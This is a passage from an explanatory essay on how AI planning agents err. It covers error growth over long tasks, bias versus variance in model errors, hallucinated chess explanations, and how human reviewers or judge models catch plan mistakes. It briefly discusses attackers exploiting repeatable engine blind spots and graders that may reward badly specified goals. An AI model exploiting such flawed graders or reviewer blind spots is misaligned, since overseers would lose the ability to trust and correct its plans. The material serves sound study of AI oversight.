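| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first choice, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the agent into the trap.

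The single-step agent is like a game engine playing without search. Its errors are the short-range ones that search removes from an engine, and FLARE reduces them with a similar kind of search. The failures that remained with FLARE came mostly from looping or stopping too soon. But FLARE's search relies on a database that shows exactly where each link leads, and open-ended planning has no equivalent.

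The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that was far from superhuman. FLARE helped larger models too, for example raising GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of questions from 58.2% to 73.6%. However, explicit search may not be the only remedy. On household tasks in a text-based world, an agent with FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, and one trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4%. Current agents have had much more of this training, so they may fall into fewer of these traps.

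### Where longer tasks break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues gradually lengthened tasks to see where agents began to fail. They either inserted steps the agent couldn't skip, such as a permission check, or joined several tasks into one. The study covers more than 700 tasks and 3,100 attempts on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

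The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 held steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later in operating systems and databases.

A constant error rate wouldn't produce a gentle decline in success followed by a collapse. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can never recover from an error, it will complete 82% of tasks with 10 steps, 67% with 20 and 45% with 40. Its success rate falls by 18 percentage points over the first 10 steps and by only 15 over the next 10. The observed pattern suggests that each step becomes riskier as the task grows. But the study measures length by the number of subtasks, and the added subtasks may have been harder or required more steps than the original ones.

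A language model assigned each failure to one of seven categories. About 72.5% of the failures were classed as problems in carrying out the task, such as planning errors, misread instructions and accumulated mistakes, and the other 27.5% as false assumptions or memory limits. The researchers checked these labels on only 40 attempts, so the split is a rough estimate. They report that planning and memory failures became more prominent in longer tasks.

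One agent shopping online set a filter for new goods but, after a long series of pages, put a refurbished item in the basket. The original instruction was still in the model's context. The mistake is easy to understand, and no single step of the task was unusual.

These agents failed on ordinary steps when there were too many of them, whereas KataGo's blind spot (premise 2) is a rare kind of position that a reviewer can recognise by looking at the board. A reviewer can easily recognise a long plan too, but a warning to distrust long plans would cover most of the plans for which people would want a superhuman planner.

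### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An engine's blind spots are mostly repeatable. In five positions from lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion search visits. Because such errors recur, they can be mapped, and an attacker can exploit them.

In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error of language models repeats. They generally gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

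error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The share of error that comes from variance is the model's error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 if its average answer is right and all its error comes from variation.

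Suppose a model answers each of two questions 30 times, and each question has two options. A right answer counts as 0 and a wrong one as 1. The model gets question A wrong every time and question B wrong six times.

| Question | Average score | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.04 | 0.16 | 1.20 |

The error-incoherence is 0.16/1.20, or about 13%. Asking each question 11 times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of getting B wrong from 20% to about 1%, assuming the attempts are independent, but the majority answer to A is still always wrong.

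The main results use a similar calculation for the probabilities a model gives to several options. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks, and questions about AI safety.

Variance accounted for a larger share of models' error on questions where they reasoned for longer and on coding tasks where they took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Variance again accounted for a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although their accuracy was similar to that of the shorter ones.

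If planners behave like this, many of their errors on long problems will appear in some attempts and not in others. If a planner makes a certain mistake in 5% of its attempts at a task, a reviewer would have to run the task 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An opponent couldn't rely on the planner making that mistake either. But a planner prone to many such rare mistakes will still err often.

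Repeated attempts help with this kind of error. Averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. A city could likewise ask for 32 drafts of its ambulance plan before acting on any of them, but it could not close the same stations 32 times and average the results.

No two drafts of a plan will be identical, so they are also harder to combine than answers to a multiple-choice question, and someone has to choose between them. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on labelled mistakes from software repair and computer use, then used it to pick one of several attempts at each task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of computer-use tasks. In bioinformatics, where Scout had no training, the rate rose only from 50.1% to 53.2%.

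Error-incoherence can't show how much error would repeat if the training goal were wrong. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers and believed that the training goals were not meaningfully flawed. They worry that if a goal were badly specified, the resulting bias would dominate as models became more capable and their other errors shrank. Planners usually lack a clear win signal, so their most persistent errors may well be repeatable ones that their graders reward.

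### Objections to the "hot mess" study

Soon after the study came out, RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that what the study calls "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model that almost never errs can have a very high error-incoherence if its few errors vary. In the example above, if the model learned the answer to question A, it would make far fewer errors, but its error-incoherence would rise from 13% to 80%.

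One of the study's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team revised its blog post to explain that the measure is separate from how often a model errs.

RobertM also argued that the study overstated its results on model size. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on hard ones, though the trend on hard questions was noisy. RobertM considered the results mixed at best and thought they gave almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. An author replied that coherence had a complex relationship with model size but an "extremely robust" one with task length, and that measured trends were a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The result on task length is more useful for planners, and RobertM accepted that the paper could have honestly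 reported it.

A commenter called even that result trivial, because any system makes more mistakes on harder tasks. This objection seems wrong, because a model can give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time. If a model gets a two-option question wrong a fraction w of the time, the variance is w(1 − w) and the total error is w, so the error-incoherence is 1 − w. If difficulty only raised w on such questions, error-incoherence would fall.

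*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a better objection to the comparison of long and short attempts. On some questions, long arguments may be able to make more of the options plausible than short arguments can. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, not the models. The critique accepts that longer attempts vary more, and that correlation is enough for a reviewer to treat unusually long reasoning as a warning sign.

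Another commenter pointed out that the measure would treat varying one's choice as incoherence, even though this can be optimal when planning against an opponent, as in rock-paper-scissors. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own causes and remedies. A reviewer who knows only that errors vary would therefore not know how to prevent them.

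### Explanations that an engine can check

Unlike a game engine, a language-model agent can explain its plan in words. This should help people understand the agent's errors if the explanation is accurate. Chess is a good place to check the accuracy, because a program can test many of the claims in an explanation.

In *Hallucinations on the Board* (August 2026), Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues gave language models 325 chess positions, each with a move, and asked them to explain the move to an intermediate player. Another language model split each explanation into small factual claims and checked them with chess tools, including Stockfish. For example, the claim that a queen on e4 attacks a bishop on b4 is false if another piece is between them. Some of the models writing explanations could also use the chess tools.

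| Model | Wrong claims without tools | Wrong claims with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | Not tested |

Many of these mistakes are very easy to understand. A beginner can see whether a queen attacks a bishop.

Judging whether a move is good is harder. The test of this skill used 265 moves, of which 41 were clearly bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, but its score implies that only five of them were. Picking 39 moves at random would have found about six bad ones. With tools, GPT-5.4 called 43 moves bad, including all 41 that were.

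That near-perfect result shows that GPT-5.4 could report Stockfish's verdict, but its explanations improved less. About one claim in eleven was still wrong. With tools, the explanations covered 44.0% of the ideas that expert commentators had mentioned, compared with 44.6% without tools, though an explanation could lose credit for giving a different but valid idea. A planner could similarly recommend a good plan but give bad reasons for it, and a reviewer who found the faults in those reasons might reject the plan.

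A fluent explanation can hide errors. The researchers collected 264 explanations in which at least half the claims were wrong. An existing language-model judge still gave 39.8% of them at least four out of five for relevance. The judge had reference commentary and engine analysis but didn't check each claim.

The judge missed errors even when it had chess tools. Four chess players, rated between 1800 and 2200 on the website Lichess, reviewed a sample of 50 claims, and all four confidently rejected 29 of them. The judge accepted 21% of those 29 with the tools and 48% without them.

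The players didn't always agree with one another either, even though they could see the engine's analysis. Depending on the pair, two players gave the same verdict on 73% to 91% of the claims. An error can therefore be hard to verify even in a game where a superhuman program has already analysed the position.

Finding an error in a long task is harder still for current models. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in an agent's attempt. The best results were 26.8% in software repair and 32.3% in computer use. Scout did better than the large models in the comparison, so much of the difficulty seems to come from a lack of suitable training. Human annotators agreed fairly well on which mistake came first, which supports premise 3 for these agents. But the annotators could understand the tasks, and the agents did not plan better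 than the annotators could.

### What changes as models improve

As models become more capable, some kinds of error disappear faster than others. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 models on several kinds of planning. In 1,109 of the tasks, a model had to write a complete plan before acting. The table compares GPT-4o (2024) with GPT-5 (2025). A plan can contain more than one type of error.

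| Share of complete plans with each error | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Violates a constraint | 43.7% | 16.4% |
| Has a fault in its logic | 36.4% | 6.3% |
| Leaves out part of the task | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Misuses a tool | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| Invents facts | 9.3% | 3.8% |
| Misunderstands the goal | 1.7% | 0.3% |

The share of correct plans rose from 19.5% to 74.5%. Every type of error became less common, but constraint violations made up 51% of the recorded errors, up from 31%.

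This looks like the clustering in premise 2, but "violates a constraint" is a very broad category, so a reviewer would know to check for violations but not which constraints the planner is likely to break. The pattern also depends on the task. When GPT-5 chose only the next few steps of a task already under way, faulty logic was its most common error (16.3%), and constraint violations were much less common (5.9%). Language models graded these plans, so the figures also depend on how well the graders recognise each type of error.

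Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5's success rate on complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4% when they added irrelevant tools to the list it could use. An agent in a real office would usually have access to many tools it didn't need, so this weakness would show up in everyday use. When a task lacked necessary information, GPT-5 declined only 40% of the time and otherwise attempted a plan that could not work.

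In the chess explanations, errors also seem to become harder to recognise as models get stronger or gain tools. The weaker models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made fewer such mistakes but lost track of the position several moves into a line of play. When models had tools, most of the remaining errors concerned tactics, such as whether an attack works or whether the opponent has a defence. Finding an overlooked defence takes a better player than spotting a misplaced piece, which a beginner can do. Lan and colleagues saw a similar change in Go, where the mistakes that remained after search were harder for amateurs to confirm.

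The effect of capability on repeatability is less clear. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. This agrees with the noisy trend on hard questions in the Qwen3 family, but both results come from systems much weaker than today's best models.

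The Go engine KataGo misjudges rings of stones very consistently, but on the hardest endgame problems its strong network could switch between winning and losing moves as the search continued. A very strong planner might therefore make both repeatable and variable errors. Repeated attempts would expose some of the variable errors, but they would tend to agree on the repeatable ones, making those wrong answers look more reliable than they are.
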